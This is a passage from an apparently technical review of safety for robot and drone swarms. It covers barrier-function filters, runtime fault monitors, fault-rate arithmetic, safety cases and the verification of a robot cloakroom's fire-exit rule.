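Wang and colleagues assign more of the braking to robots that can brake harder. A robot that does not know how hard its neighbour can brake starts with a low guess and raises it as it observes the neighbour accelerating. The proof holds as long as the guess is no higher than the true value.

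That condition could fail if a motor breaks. The method never lowers its guess of a neighbour's braking limit, so a robot could keep relying on braking that the neighbour no longer has. Robots would need a message that a neighbour's limit has fallen, and shared health reports could carry it.

### Tests on real robots

Wang and colleagues tested the filter on three small wheeled robots and one larger robot that braked only a quarter as hard. The planner, which had no collision avoidance of its own, sent the robots straight across a rectangle to swap corners. The small robots turned aside while the large one kept going, and all four reached their destinations. The Robotarium, a laboratory where outside researchers can program robots remotely, also uses such a filter to make the researchers' commands safe. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes an experiment in which ten small robots swapped positions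 with the filter active.

*Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports three test flights by one drone through obstacles in a netted space, with no collisions. The planner followed a straight line about 5.5 metres long, and the filter pushed the drone sideways around obstacles. The filter ran 250 times a second on an onboard computer. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes control barrier functions on an F-16 test jet.

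These tests show that the filter can run quickly enough on real machines. They provide little evidence about how it handles bad position data, because motion-capture cameras measured the positions in both the quadrotor flights and the test by Wang and colleagues, and a drone on a hillside has no such system. None of the tests with small robots or the quadrotor was designed to measure safety around people, and three flights are far too few to estimate a failure rate.

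### Telling the swarm about a fault

A filter can stop a damaged drone from doing something dangerous, but neighbouring drones may still plan as if it will finish its share of a search. Giacomossi and colleagues propose a monitor that limits the drone and reports the damage. Their design is a concept, with no hardware or flight tests.

The monitor would have its own hardware and its own connection to the flight computer, so a crash in the swarm software or a flood of messages on the main network could not block it. Aviation standards set how rigorously engineers must develop each part, on a scale from A (strictest) to E. The monitor would be at level B, flight control at C and the swarm software at D.

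The monitor describes the drone's navigation, propulsion and communication separately as nominal, degraded or failed. The main rules are:

| Warning sign | State | Monitor's response |
|---|---|---|
| A motor's speed doesn't match its command, or the battery voltage is too low | Propulsion degraded | Limit the drone's speed |
| The satellite position is too uncertain | Navigation failed | Land |
| The swarm's regular signal stops, or the radio signal is too weak | Communication failed | Return to base |

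Giacomossi and colleagues work through a case in which one of a drone's six motors loses 40% of its thrust:

1. Within 50 milliseconds, the monitor detects the fault.
2. By 100 milliseconds, it has limited the drone's speed and made the flight computer rebalance the other motors.
3. By 200 milliseconds, the drone has broadcast its new health state.
4. By 500 milliseconds, its neighbours have worked out that it can no longer fly its search path precisely. They then take over its area, and the damaged drone becomes a radio relay.

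The drones assign each task to the drone with the lowest score. A drone's score rises with its distance from the task, and poor health adds a penalty. For a degraded drone, this penalty is infinite for tasks that need agile flying, so it never gets one, but finite for acting as a relay. If the relay penalty equals 150 metres of distance, a degraded drone 50 metres from the relay point scores 200, so a healthy drone 180 metres away would get the job. The degraded drone would get it if the nearest healthy one were 250 metres away.

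This could help when a robot's motors have failed but its signals still work, the kind of fault that held back the e-puck swarm. The robot would report the fault, so its neighbours would not have to infer it from its movements. The reassignment also makes it less likely that an area with a casualty goes unsearched. Giacomossi and colleagues acknowledge that checking such a planner, and checking how quickly its members agree on a new plan, is still an open problem.

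### How many faults the monitor has to catch

The design aims to keep uncontrolled crashes below one per 10 million hours for each drone. Giacomossi and colleagues assume that the flight computer fails once per 10,000 hours, and that the monitor itself fails undetected once per 100 million hours. If C is the share of dangerous faults that the monitor catches and contains, the target is

0.0001(1 − C) + 0.00000001 < 0.0000001

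Subtracting the monitor's own failures leaves 0.00000009 for the faults it misses. Dividing by 0.0001 gives

1 − C < 0.0009, so C > 0.9991

The monitor must therefore catch more than 99.91% of dangerous faults. If the flight computer failed ten times as often, the monitor would have to catch more than 99.991% of them, and if it failed a tenth as often, the threshold would drop to 99.1%.

To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's coverage exceeds 0.9991, a team would have to inject about 3,300 faults, and the monitor would have to catch every one. The test faults would also have to be a fair sample of those that occur in flight, including ones nobody has thought of.

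The formula also has no separate term for motors, propellers or batteries. If, for example, dangerous motor faults happened once per 1,000 hours, the monitor would have to contain more than 99.99% of all faults. The calculation helps set a requirement but does not predict how often these drones would crash.

It also does not give the rate for the swarm. If ten drones each just meet the limit, the chance that at least one will crash in a given hour is about one in a million, ten times the chance for a single drone. With 100 drones, the chance is about one in 100,000. A regulator therefore has to decide whether the limit applies to each drone or to the whole operation.

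Giacomossi and colleagues give no such calculation for collisions between drones, which they aim to keep below one per billion hours. In their fault diagram, two drones on a collision course hit each other only if both the swarm's planning and each drone's own collision avoidance fail. But both functions run on the same mission computer, so one fault could disable both. The monitor would then send the drone to safety without its usual collision avoidance, though the design's altitude corridors would help keep it clear of other drones.

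### Two figures that don't support the claims

The 100-millisecond target in the motor example is too slow for the paper's own sample values. A 60-newton imbalance on an arm 0.5 metres long, with a moment of inertia of 0.25, makes the drone rotate at an increasing rate:

60 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 120 radians per second squared

Giacomossi and colleagues take 30 degrees, or 0.524 radians, as the greatest tilt from which the drone can recover. It reaches that angle after

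√(2 × 0.524 / 120) ≈ 0.093 seconds

The drone would lose control after about 93 milliseconds, before the monitor had finished responding. By 100 milliseconds it would have tilted about 34 degrees. The paper gives a range of 80 to 150 milliseconds for loss of control and treats this as support for the 100-millisecond response target, but that target is safe only if the drone takes longer than 100 milliseconds to lose control.

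The sample imbalance may be too pessimistic, though. Each motor on a hovering six-motor, 10-kilogram drone provides only about 16 newtons. Losing 40% of that would leave roughly 280 milliseconds by the same formula. A drone climbing hard or countering a gust would have less time, so a designer would need to measure the worst case on the actual aircraft.

The other error concerns the chance of a second failure on the way home. The paper multiplies a failure rate of 0.0001 per hour by a ten-minute return, gets about 0.000017, and says this is below the limit of 0.0000001 per hour. The result is about 170 times larger than the limit, and the comparison is also invalid because the first figure is the chance of a failure during a single return, while the second is an hourly rate.

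To get an hourly rate, the chance has to be multiplied by how often the first failure happens:

0.0001 × 0.000017 ≈ 0.0000000017 per hour

That is 1.7 per billion hours, about one-sixtieth of the limit, so the paper's conclusion still holds. This assumes that the second failure is independent of the first, which may be optimistic for a drone whose remaining motors have to work harder.

It also assumes that the drone goes straight home, whereas in the motor example it stays in the air as a relay. If it stayed up for an hour, the rate would be about 10 per billion hours, a tenth of the limit. For a swarm above rescuers, bringing the damaged drone down somewhere clear would usually be safer than keeping it as a relay, unless the search depended on its radio.

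### A neighbour that lies about its position

Monitors on separate vehicles can protect a whole group if they all follow the same rules. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues prove this in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) for a design in which each vehicle has its own planner, monitor and backup controller. Each pair of neighbours shares responsibility for staying apart, and the group is safe if every pair is. In their flocking example, the proof relies on each vehicle accurately sensing its neighbours' positions and speeds.

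A false report breaks that condition. Suppose one of the two robots in the braking example reports a position 2.5 metres further away than its true position. The other robot's filter keeps the reported distance above 1 metre, but the robots collide when the reported distance is still 2.5 metres.

Adding the largest expected error to the minimum distance would prevent this, but a 5-metre error would raise the minimum from 1 metre to 6, which leaves little room for drones that fly 6 to 10 metres apart. It would usually be better for the filter to use distances the vehicle measures itself, with a camera or radio, and to treat its neighbours' reports as a cross-check.

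Accurate measurements are not enough if the neighbour doesn't brake. In the same example, two cooperating robots must start braking by the time they are 3 metres apart. If only one responds, it must start at 5 metres, then stop and reverse to keep its distance. A filter designed to rely on both vehicles braking therefore protects less well against a compromised vehicle than against a cooperating one.

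A barrier-function filter still helps when the danger is a fixed obstacle whose position the drone knows, like the tower in the earlier example. It would make clearance from the tower a limit instead of one term in a sum. A neighbour with a false position could still pull the drone off its route, but not into the tower. This follows from how the filter works, and would be worth testing by repeating the SwarmFuzz searches with such a filter.

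Health reports can also be false. In the design by Giacomossi and colleagues, the monitor sends the health state to the swarm software, which broadcasts it. The design authenticates the links, but an attacker who controlled that software might change the state before sending it. If the monitor signed the state, neighbours could detect the change, although the attacker could still withhold the message.

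### An error that every vehicle shares

A monitor offers little protection from a sensor error if it uses the same sensor as the planner. If the same error shifts every drone's position estimate, the filters still keep the drones apart, but a filter that enforces a geofence puts the fence in the wrong place for all of them.

The navigation rule in Giacomossi and colleagues' design might not catch a false satellite signal. It uses a standard measure of how well the satellites are spread across the sky, and the spread can be good even when the position is false. The design also compares several receivers on each drone, which would help if one failed but not if the same false signal reached all of them.

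Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking the data before the monitor acts on it. A monitor can look for signals that stop arriving and for values outside a reasonable range. A backup manoeuvre based on bad data can be worse than none. If the F-16 system had wrong data about which way was up, it could have rolled the jet upside down and pulled it into the ground. Its designers therefore designed it not to activate after such a failure.

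The monitor can also share a power supply or clock with the computer it checks. Giacomossi and colleagues assume that the two fail independently, and they list this assumption as a limitation. If just one dangerous fault in 1,000 also disabled the monitor, their target would be missed, because coverage could not exceed 0.999 and the crash rate would be at least 1.1 per 10 million hours.

Monitors can also endanger people when a shared cause triggers them all, even if each one responds correctly. If interference cuts the swarm's radio links, every drone follows its rule and returns to base at the same time, which risks collisions.

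TII's *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance* argues that monitors designed for single vehicles may fail to protect groups. It proposes monitoring at three levels. Each drone checks itself, a more capable drone combines reports from those nearby, and a control station oversees the whole mission. The most serious problems are reported directly to the control station.

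The idea is sensible, since no single drone can detect that 300 others are also out of position. But TII gives no test results for it, and the upper levels depend on radio links that may fail in the same incident. Each drone would still need its own safe response for when it loses contact with the upper levels.

### Limits that conflict in a crowd

Wang and colleagues warn that in crowded situations several limits may conflict, leaving the filter with no safe command to choose.

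*Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) gives an idea of how often this happens, at least in simulation. In one experiment, drones collided in all 720 runs without a safety filter and in none with it. Across all the experiments, drones overlapped slightly despite the filter in five of the proposed controller's 21,088 runs. Four of these were traffic jams in swarms of 150 or 300 drones, and the fifth had four times the baseline noise. When no safe move existed, the filter chose the move that broke the limits least.

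Five in 21,088 is an impressive result, and each overlap was less than 1% of a drone's diameter. Some other methods of assigning places in the formation produced deeper overlaps and also more jams, because more drones waited in the same spot. So the planner affects safety even when a filter checks its commands. The filter also made the swarm take 14% to 23% longer to get into formation. Designing a filter that is safe even in jams remains an open problem.

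When a vehicle near people can't keep its minimum distance from everything, its move should depend on what it might hit. Suppose someone walks towards a robot in a corridor while another robot waits close behind it. Reversing would bring it too close to the other robot, and staying put would leave it too close to the person. A filter that ranked distance from people above distance from robots would let the robots bump gently to keep clear of the person, while one that treated all distances alike might not.

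Separate monitors can conflict too. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would. If a drone is about to both hit the ground and cross its geofence, it avoids the ground, even if that means crossing the fence. That could be a poor choice for a display drone whose motors cut out at the outer fence, because crossing it would make the drone fall. A combined monitor could look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits, but it would cost more and take longer to develop.

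Robots that stay within every limit may still stop and wait for each other indefinitely. Wang and colleagues report such deadlocks and note that safety is still guaranteed, although the task goes unfinished. By safety they mean that nothing collides, so robots deadlocked in a doorway during an evacuation would count as safe, as would a drone that never delivers its defibrillator.

### Vehicles too small for the hardware

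Giacomossi and colleagues intend their design for drones heavier than 10 kilograms, because the separate monitor, duplicate computers and extra wiring add weight and use power. That rules out display drones like those in Melbourne and Orlando, which weighed about a kilogram or less.

A drone heavy enough to carry the monitor's hardware is also more dangerous if it falls. Ignoring air resistance, a 10-kilogram drone would hit the ground with about ten times the energy of the Orlando drone falling from the same height. The extra weight would probably be worth it if the monitor really cut uncontrolled crashes from one per 10,000 hours to one per 10 million, but a lighter drone without the monitor might be safer if the reduction were much smaller.

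TII also lists computing power as a limit on small drones, and claims that the difficulty of monitoring a fleet grows exponentially with its size. That claim seems too pessimistic for keeping vehicles apart. Ten drones form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950, a steep but not exponential rise. Wang and colleagues prove that each robot only has to consider neighbours within a certain distance, so the work per robot depends more on how crowded the area is than on how large the swarm is.

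Small vehicles can therefore probably run a filter as ordinary software on the computer they already have. The filter would catch a dangerous command from the planner or a neighbour's influence, which covers many of the cascades described so far. It would not help if that computer crashed, because the filter would stop at the same moment as the flight controls.

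## Safety requirements, safety cases and verification for swarm behaviour

Even if every robot in a building passes its own safety tests, the group can still block a fire exit. Suppose each robot stops when another gets too close, which is sensible for a single robot. Four robots, each 25 centimetres wide, would fill a one-metre doorway if they stopped there side by side. None would be faulty, and tests on single robots would not have revealed the problem.

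Whoever approves a swarm therefore needs evidence about the group as a whole. Developers usually present it in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The most detailed work on safety cases for self-organising swarms is about the robot cloakroom, which so far exists only in simulation and a small laboratory.

### Robot standards in 2026

In 2023, Abeywickrama and colleagues wrote that international safety standards for industrial and service robots covered the safety of individual robots but not of a swarm as a whole. Some of these standards have since changed, but the claim still seems to hold, judging by the scopes that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes.

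The main standard for industrial robots has two parts, both with new editions. Part 1 treats the robot as an incomplete machine and excludes airborne robots (ISO, 2025). Part 2 covers complete installations but excludes service robots that the public can reach, such as those in a cloakroom. According to ISO, a revision of the standard for personal care robots has reached its final draft. In April 2026, ISO also had a working draft of requirements common to industrial and service robots.

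The project that comes closest to addressing group-level safety is a planned ISO series on infrastructure for robots, which includes systems for managing shared space alongside lifts and automatic doors. Such a system might keep two robots from entering the same corridor at the same time, but developers and regulators would still have to work out how to show that emergent behaviour is safe.

### The six stages of AERoS

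AERoS is an assurance method for swarms, adapted from one for machine-learning software. Traditional engineering moves from requirements to design, testing and deployment. A team using AERoS expects to repeat steps because it cannot specify the swarm's group behaviour directly. It writes rules for each robot, observes what the group does, and then revises the rules or the requirements.

Abeywickrama and colleagues list blocked paths among the cloakroom's hazards, but they don't follow any hazard through the whole process. The last column of this table does so for a blocked fire exit.

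| Stage | What the team does | Blocked fire exit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describes the room, the robots and the hazards, and sets safety requirements for the whole swarm | The swarm must not stop people leaving |
| 2. Requirements | Turns these into measurable limits | No robot may enter a marked zone at the exit |
| 3. Data | Decides what to measure and which conditions the tests must include | Record every robot's position, with and without faults |
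| 4. Behaviour | Designs each robot's rules and tests whether the swarm does its job | Robots deliver jackets and avoid obstacles |
| 5. Verification | Checks the swarm against the limits from stage 2 | Look for any entry into the zone |
| 6. Deployment | Tests real robots in realistic conditions and logs differences from the earlier tests | Repeat the test in the real room, with a way to shut down the whole swarm |

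Each stage also produces part of the safety case. The team draws it as a diagram that links every claim to its evidence. For the fire exit, the argument might run:

1. During an event, the swarm does not block the exit.
2. Keeping robots out of the zone is enough, because the zone covers the full width of the door. (Evidence: the room plan.)
3. Robots stay out of the zone, even when some have faults. (Evidence: verification results.)
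4. The tests resemble the real cloakroom. (Evidence: a comparison of simulated and real robots.)
5. If a robot gets in anyway, a worker notices and removes it in time. (Evidence: practice drills.)

This layout lets a reviewer challenge one line at a time. Line 5 looks weak because a worker may be busy or have left the building. Practitioners who took part in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) thought that safety arguments for autonomous robots should show that the robots can manage failures without human oversight.

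### The cloakroom requirements

Abeywickrama and colleagues set limits for normal operation, for operation with faults and for the worst acceptable case. These are some of them:

| Subject | Limit |
|---|---|
| Speed near an attendee | Under 0.25 m/s within 3 metres |
| Speed near a trained worker | Under 0.5 m/s within 2 metres |
| Encounters, in which a robot comes within 2 metres of a person | Fewer than 10 per 1,000 seconds for the whole swarm, or 20 with faults |
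| Encounters when 10% of robots lose all communication | Less than a 10% rise |
| Encounters when half the wheels fail on 50% of robots | Less than a 10% rise |
| Collisions at over 0.5 m/s | Fewer than one a day, or two with faults |
| Robots stationary for over 10 seconds outside the delivery area | Fewer than 10% of the swarm |
| Weight | Under 3 kg, carrying under 2 kg |

The speed limits greatly reduce a robot's kinetic energy. A loaded 5-kilogram robot has 10 joules at 2 metres per second, the top speed of the laboratory robots, but 0.16 joules at 0.25 metres per second. At the lower speed, it is more likely to trip someone than to injure them by hitting them.

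The researchers based their thresholds on the hazards, what they could measure and what was realistic for these robots. They cite no injury data or evacuation times. The threshold of 0.25 metres per second is therefore a plausible engineering choice, but they haven't shown that it is safe.

An expert in safety-critical systems reviewed the requirements. The researchers report that they then validated all but one in a detailed simulation of the four-metre-square laboratory, but they give no results and don't say how many simulations they ran. Validating a requirement means checking that it is the right one to set, not that a finished swarm meets it.

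They left out the requirement that people carry devices that report their location to the robots. The speed limits may depend on these devices, because a robot has to detect that a person is nearby and identify whether that person is a trained worker. An attendee might easily leave the device in a jacket they hand in.

Some of the limits would also be hard to use at a real event. If every handover brings a robot within 2 metres of somebody, the limit of nine encounters per 1,000 seconds allows about 32 handovers an hour. The cloakroom is meant for events with up to 10,000 attendees, and returning that many jackets at this rate would take nearly 13 days.

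The limit on extra encounters also needs a lot of testing. With nine encounters in a normal run, one extra is an 11% rise, so a team would have to compare averages over many runs. If encounters happen at random and the communication fault has no effect on their number, the team would need roughly 150 runs with the fault and 150 without to have an 80% chance of showing that the rise is under 10%.

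Another requirement limits the rise in hard collisions to 0.1% when 10% of the robots lose communication. If the swarm normally had one such collision every two days, the limit would allow one extra collision in 2,000 days, which is too rare to check with real robots before the cloakroom opens.

The limit on the percentage of stationary robots doesn't protect the fire exit, because it doesn't restrict where robots stop. In a swarm of 50, four stationary robots could fill the doorway without exceeding the limit, since they are only 8% of the swarm.

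### Checking the fire-exit rule in four ways

In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) added a rule limiting where robots may be near the exit. No robot may enter an inner zone of 85 by 185 centimetres at the exit, and no more than one at a time may be in the 50-centimetre buffer around it.

The swarm had five robots, which searched at random for three carriers and took them to the opposite side of a 3.7-metre-square arena. Each run lasted 200 seconds. The researchers examined the swarm in four ways:

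| Method | Amount of testing | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal model | Every path through the model | Whether the model allows the rule to be broken, and how soon | Depends on the simulation data behind it |
| Simple simulation | 1,000 runs | How behaviour varies over many runs | Robots detect objects perfectly, and carriers vanish on delivery |
| Detailed simulation | 10 runs | The effects of friction, collisions and noise | Too few runs to find rare events |
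| Real robots | 5 runs | What the actual machines do | Very few runs, with gaps in the tracking |

The formal model does not follow individual robots. It counts how many are searching, picking up or dropping off, and how many have interrupted each of these tasks to avoid something. Suppose a searching robot has a 30% chance of having to avoid something at each step, and otherwise a 10% chance of finding a carrier. The chance that it starts picking one up is

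(1 − 0.3) × 0.1 = 0.07

It has a 63% chance of continuing to search. A program called a model checker explores every path that such steps allow and, if a path breaks a rule, outputs that path as a counterexample.

All four methods showed that the swarm broke the fire-exit rule. In the counterexample from the model built from the simple simulation, a robot was in the inner zone by step 11 of 200. The researchers also measured how long the robots spent in each zone. The first row of this table counts one-second steps in the model, and the other rows give averages over the runs.

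| | Robot in inner zone | More than one in outer zone | One in outer zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model from the simple simulation | 14 s | Not given | Not given |
| Detailed simulation | 46 s | 11 s | 31 s |
| Real robots | 73 s | 44 s | 80 s |

The results got worse as the tests became more realistic. With real robots, the outer zone contained more than one robot for four times as long as the detailed simulation predicted. Under a looser rule that allowed a robot in the inner zone for up to 60 seconds, the swarm would have passed on average in the detailed simulation but failed with real robots.

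The real figures are uncertain because the cameras sometimes lost track of a robot, for example when it was under a carrier. They recorded 79% to 90% of the positions they should have, and the longest gap was 22.8 seconds. Five runs are also too few to average out random movement.

The violations themselves are not surprising, because the robots had no instructions about the exit. The zones were tape on the floor, and the tape did not affect how the robots moved. The inner zone covers about 11.5% of the arena, so if five robots were spread evenly at random, at least one would be in it for

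1 − (1 − 0.115)⁵ ≈ 46% of the time

The real robots achieved 37%. The study is therefore better evidence that these methods can detect a dangerous group behaviour than evidence about a swarm designed to keep exits clear.

The word "formal" can also suggest more certainty than the model provides. The model checker covers every path in the model, but the researchers built the model from averaged simulation data. If the simulations left out a slippery floor or a crowd, the model did too, and even a proof that no robot ever entered the zone would not have covered those conditions.

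The work turned up problems the researchers were not looking for. Simulated robots spent more time avoiding things than doing their tasks, so they might keep moving without getting anything done. Verification engineers also noticed that the simple simulation had no separate state for dropping off a carrier, and the designers added one.

The proposed remedy for the blocked exit is a Bluetooth beacon that signals robots to stay away. This would probably help, but if the beacon failed, every robot would lose the warning at once, so each robot should also store the exit's location.

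### Finding hazards with HAZOP and STPA

None of these tests would have covered the fire exit if nobody had thought of it. Engineers have several methods for finding hazards before they build anything. Two of the best known are HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis) and STPA (systems-theoretic process analysis).

HAZOP comes from the process industries, such as chemical plants. A team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to something the system is supposed to do, and discusses what each deviation could cause. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) adapts the method to robots that work with people. In one example, a robotic walker should be in front of a patient before helping them to stand. If "no" is applied to that condition, the robot is in the wrong place when the patient tries to stand, and the patient may fall.

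System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines how a system is controlled. The team lists the losses it wants to prevent, diagrams who or what controls each part of the system, and looks for commands that would be unsafe in some situation. It then works out how each unsafe command could arise. The method can identify ways an accident could happen even when every part works as designed.

Here is how the two methods might handle the blocked fire exit:

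| HAZOP: "robots keep out of the exit zone" | STPA: commands that can be unsafe |
|---|---|
| No: a robot has no record of the zone | A robot moves away from a neighbour when the only free space is in the zone |
| Part of: only some robots have the map of a new exit route | A robot stops for a person while it is in the doorway |
| More: so many robots back away from a crowd that the last ones have nowhere else to go | The supervisor stops every robot while some are in the zone |
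| Late: a robot detects the zone after entering it | The supervisor orders robots to clear the exit, but only some receive the order |

STPA seems the better starting point for a swarm. The first three commands in its column are normally safety measures, so a team that looked only for faults could miss them. HAZOP is good at finding missing, late or partial information. It can also find interactions, as the "more" row shows, but only if a participant thinks of them.

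HAZOP also produces long lists. Guiochet's example of standing up has nine conditions and six guide words, which gives 54 deviations. Combining the deviations of two such robots would give 54 × 54, or 2,916, pairs. He notes that the method can become unmanageable when a team considers too many deviations, and that no single method finds every hazard.

STPA also has limits when applied to groups. A diagram of one robot and its neighbour can show how one pushes the other towards the exit, but not how four robots fill a doorway. The University of York's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* raises the question of whether STPA can deal with emergence at all. The method also gives little help in estimating how likely a hazard is, according to *Digital Twins for Trust Building in Autonomous Drones through Dynamic Safety Evaluation* (2023).

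*Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (2020) points out that both methods rely heavily on human reasoning and knowledge of the field, which makes them harder to apply to new and complex systems. A team should therefore also use software to search for safety problems, as in the automated search for collision weaknesses.

Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, applied a coordination-focused version of STPA to a five-day Norwegian course in which operators swapped between two roles and managed up to three drones. Operators sometimes could not tell whether a message from a colleague was an order or a suggestion, which delayed tasks. Alerts sometimes overwhelmed them during flights with several drones. They were also unsure whether a drone would continue a task it had started.

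The researchers sensibly proposed clearer displays of authority and task status, and more practice in realistic scenarios. But the detailed analysis covers only a few training sessions with very small groups, so it can't show how often such confusion would lead to an accident or whether the changes would prevent one.

### A checklist for groups

Hunt and Hauert (2020), in *A checklist for safe robot swarms*, offer a simpler tool with ten questions. Four are about ethics, the law, whether anyone can analyse failures, and whether users can prevent unwanted behaviour. The other six form pairs:

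| Subject | Question about each robot | Question about the swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Can a robot harm people, animals or the environment? | Can the emergent behaviour do so? |
| Behaviour | Can a robot's behaviour make the operation unsafe? | Can a failure of the emergent behaviour do so? |
| Security | Can someone hack a robot? | Can someone subvert the group's behaviour? |

The list is useful mainly for its last column. In a warehouse example, Hunt and Hauert use that column to ask whether robots could block the exits.

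Hunt and Hauert's main example is an imaginary swarm of 100 small floating robots that look for pollution in a harbour. To stop the swarm, an operator sends a message that makes the robots gather in one place for collection. However, in discussing physical harm, Hunt and Hauert warn that this gathering could damage boats. The checklist would work better if the team asked all ten questions again about each safety measure, such as this stop message.

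Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025), in *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*, built on the list and applied it to larger systems. One is an imaginary firefighting swarm of 30 large aircraft, on duty over California day and night for three months. Their assessment includes these risks:

| Risk | Likelihood | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions, crashes or drops in the wrong place | Medium | Verify each aircraft, give the swarm a safe fallback and record data |
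| The swarm puts out a fire that someone lit on purpose | High | Require human approval before it acts |
| People trust the swarm too much | Medium | Test thoroughly and work closely with firefighters |
| Nobody can tell who operates the aircraft | Medium | Mark the aircraft clearly |

The ratings cover likelihood but not severity, so a crash gets the same rating as poor markings. A safety case would need both.

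The proposed fallback for unexpected behaviour is to loiter. Thirty aircraft can loiter safely only if each has its own space, away from the others and from any helicopters at the fire. Waiting for human approval also carries a risk, because the fire may grow in the meantime. The team would need to test both measures on the whole swarm.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a swarm completes 3,000 trials without blocking an exit. If the true chance of failure were 0.1% per trial, the chance of such a clean record would be

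0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If the failure rate were above about 0.1% per trial, the chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure would be less than about 5%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%, a limit that is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. A single failure in the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

The same calculation shows what the cloakroom trials could have established if they had all gone perfectly:

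| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate they leave open, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 (real robots) | 45% |
| 10 (detailed simulation) | 26% |
| 1,000 (simple simulation) | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even if the real robots had kept the exit clear in every test run, the swarm's true rate of blocking it could still have been almost half.

A failure rate per trial can also make a swarm seem safer than it is. Each cloakroom trial lasted 200 seconds, so a rate of 0.1% per trial is about one failure every 56 hours of operation, which a busy cloakroom could reach in a couple of weeks.

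Civil aviation commonly aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which is far beyond what trials alone can show. They would need about three billion flight hours without such a failure, or roughly 340,000 years of non-stop flying. Giacomossi and colleagues treat emergent behaviour as a certification problem and propose onboard monitors to limit it.

The calculation also requires the trials to be independent and to resemble real use. If the 30 firefighting aircraft flew continuously for 90 days without a crash, their 64,800 aircraft hours would support a limit of about one crash per 21,600 aircraft hours. But a storm could hit all 30 together, so only the 2,160 hours the swarm spent in the air would count towards a limit for storms. That limit would be about one event per 720 hours, and it would be weak evidence about storms if the season had been calm.

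Separate layers of protection can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose robots enter the exit zone in fewer than 0.1% of trials, and an independent override fails to stop them in fewer than 0.1% of those cases. The combined rate is then below one in a million. The team could test each layer in about 3,000 trials, although it would have to force robots towards the zone to test the override. If neither set of trials produced a failure, the team could be more than 99% confident that the combined rate was below one in a million. But this calculation would be wrong if one fault, such as a bad map, could disable both layers.

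### More robots, real people and new software

A test with five robots is weak evidence of how fifty will behave. The cloakroom requirements allow up to four robots and boxes per square metre, but the 2024 trials started with eight objects in 13.7 square metres, or about 0.6 per square metre. Jams might occur only at higher densities than those tested.

The requirements limit the robots' radio range to 5 metres. That covers almost all of a four-metre-square laboratory, but in a large hall two groups of robots could be out of contact and head for the same exit.

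Engineers can check a larger swarm by verifying each vehicle's design first and then working out what the combined specifications imply for the group. O'Halloran, Tudor and Simmonds (2019), in *Verifying Behaviour of Swarms of Autonomous Cyber Physical Systems*, describe using this approach for large swarms of simple robots and small swarms of sea vessels. Engineers can also run many simulations to estimate how often a group behaviour appears, as Herd, Luck and colleagues (2015) propose in *Approximate verification of swarm-based systems*. Both methods should help, but a regulator would still be wise to approve only the range of swarm sizes that the team has tested. That range needs a minimum as well as a maximum, since some swarms stop working when they lose too many members.

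People are harder to test than robots, and the 2024 trials included none. A robot can slow down near an attendee, but it can't stop a curious child from walking up to it, so whether a swarm stays within the limit on encounters depends partly on how visitors behave. During a fire alarm, people may hurry back for their coats while the robots retreat from them towards the exit. Evacuation drills with real people would provide much better evidence than simulations in which visitors walk calmly along set paths, but the drills have to keep the volunteers safe.

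A small software change can also invalidate earlier safety evidence. For example, making each robot keep further away from people makes it safer on its own, but a crowd may then force the swarm into the corners, where it could block a fire exit. Onboard monitors don't show that the new group behaviour is safe. The team should rerun the group simulations after every change that affects movement or communication, then repeat at least some trials with real robots.

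Verification should also test the software update process. If only some of the robots have been updated, the swarm is running a mix of versions that may not have been tested together. The simplest solution is to keep all the robots parked until every one has the update.

Winfield and colleagues propose a governance board with the power to order changes to a swarm's operation. It would watch the swarm closely during a probationary period and less closely once unexpected behaviour became rare. A serious accident would put the swarm back on probation, and a major software update probably should too.
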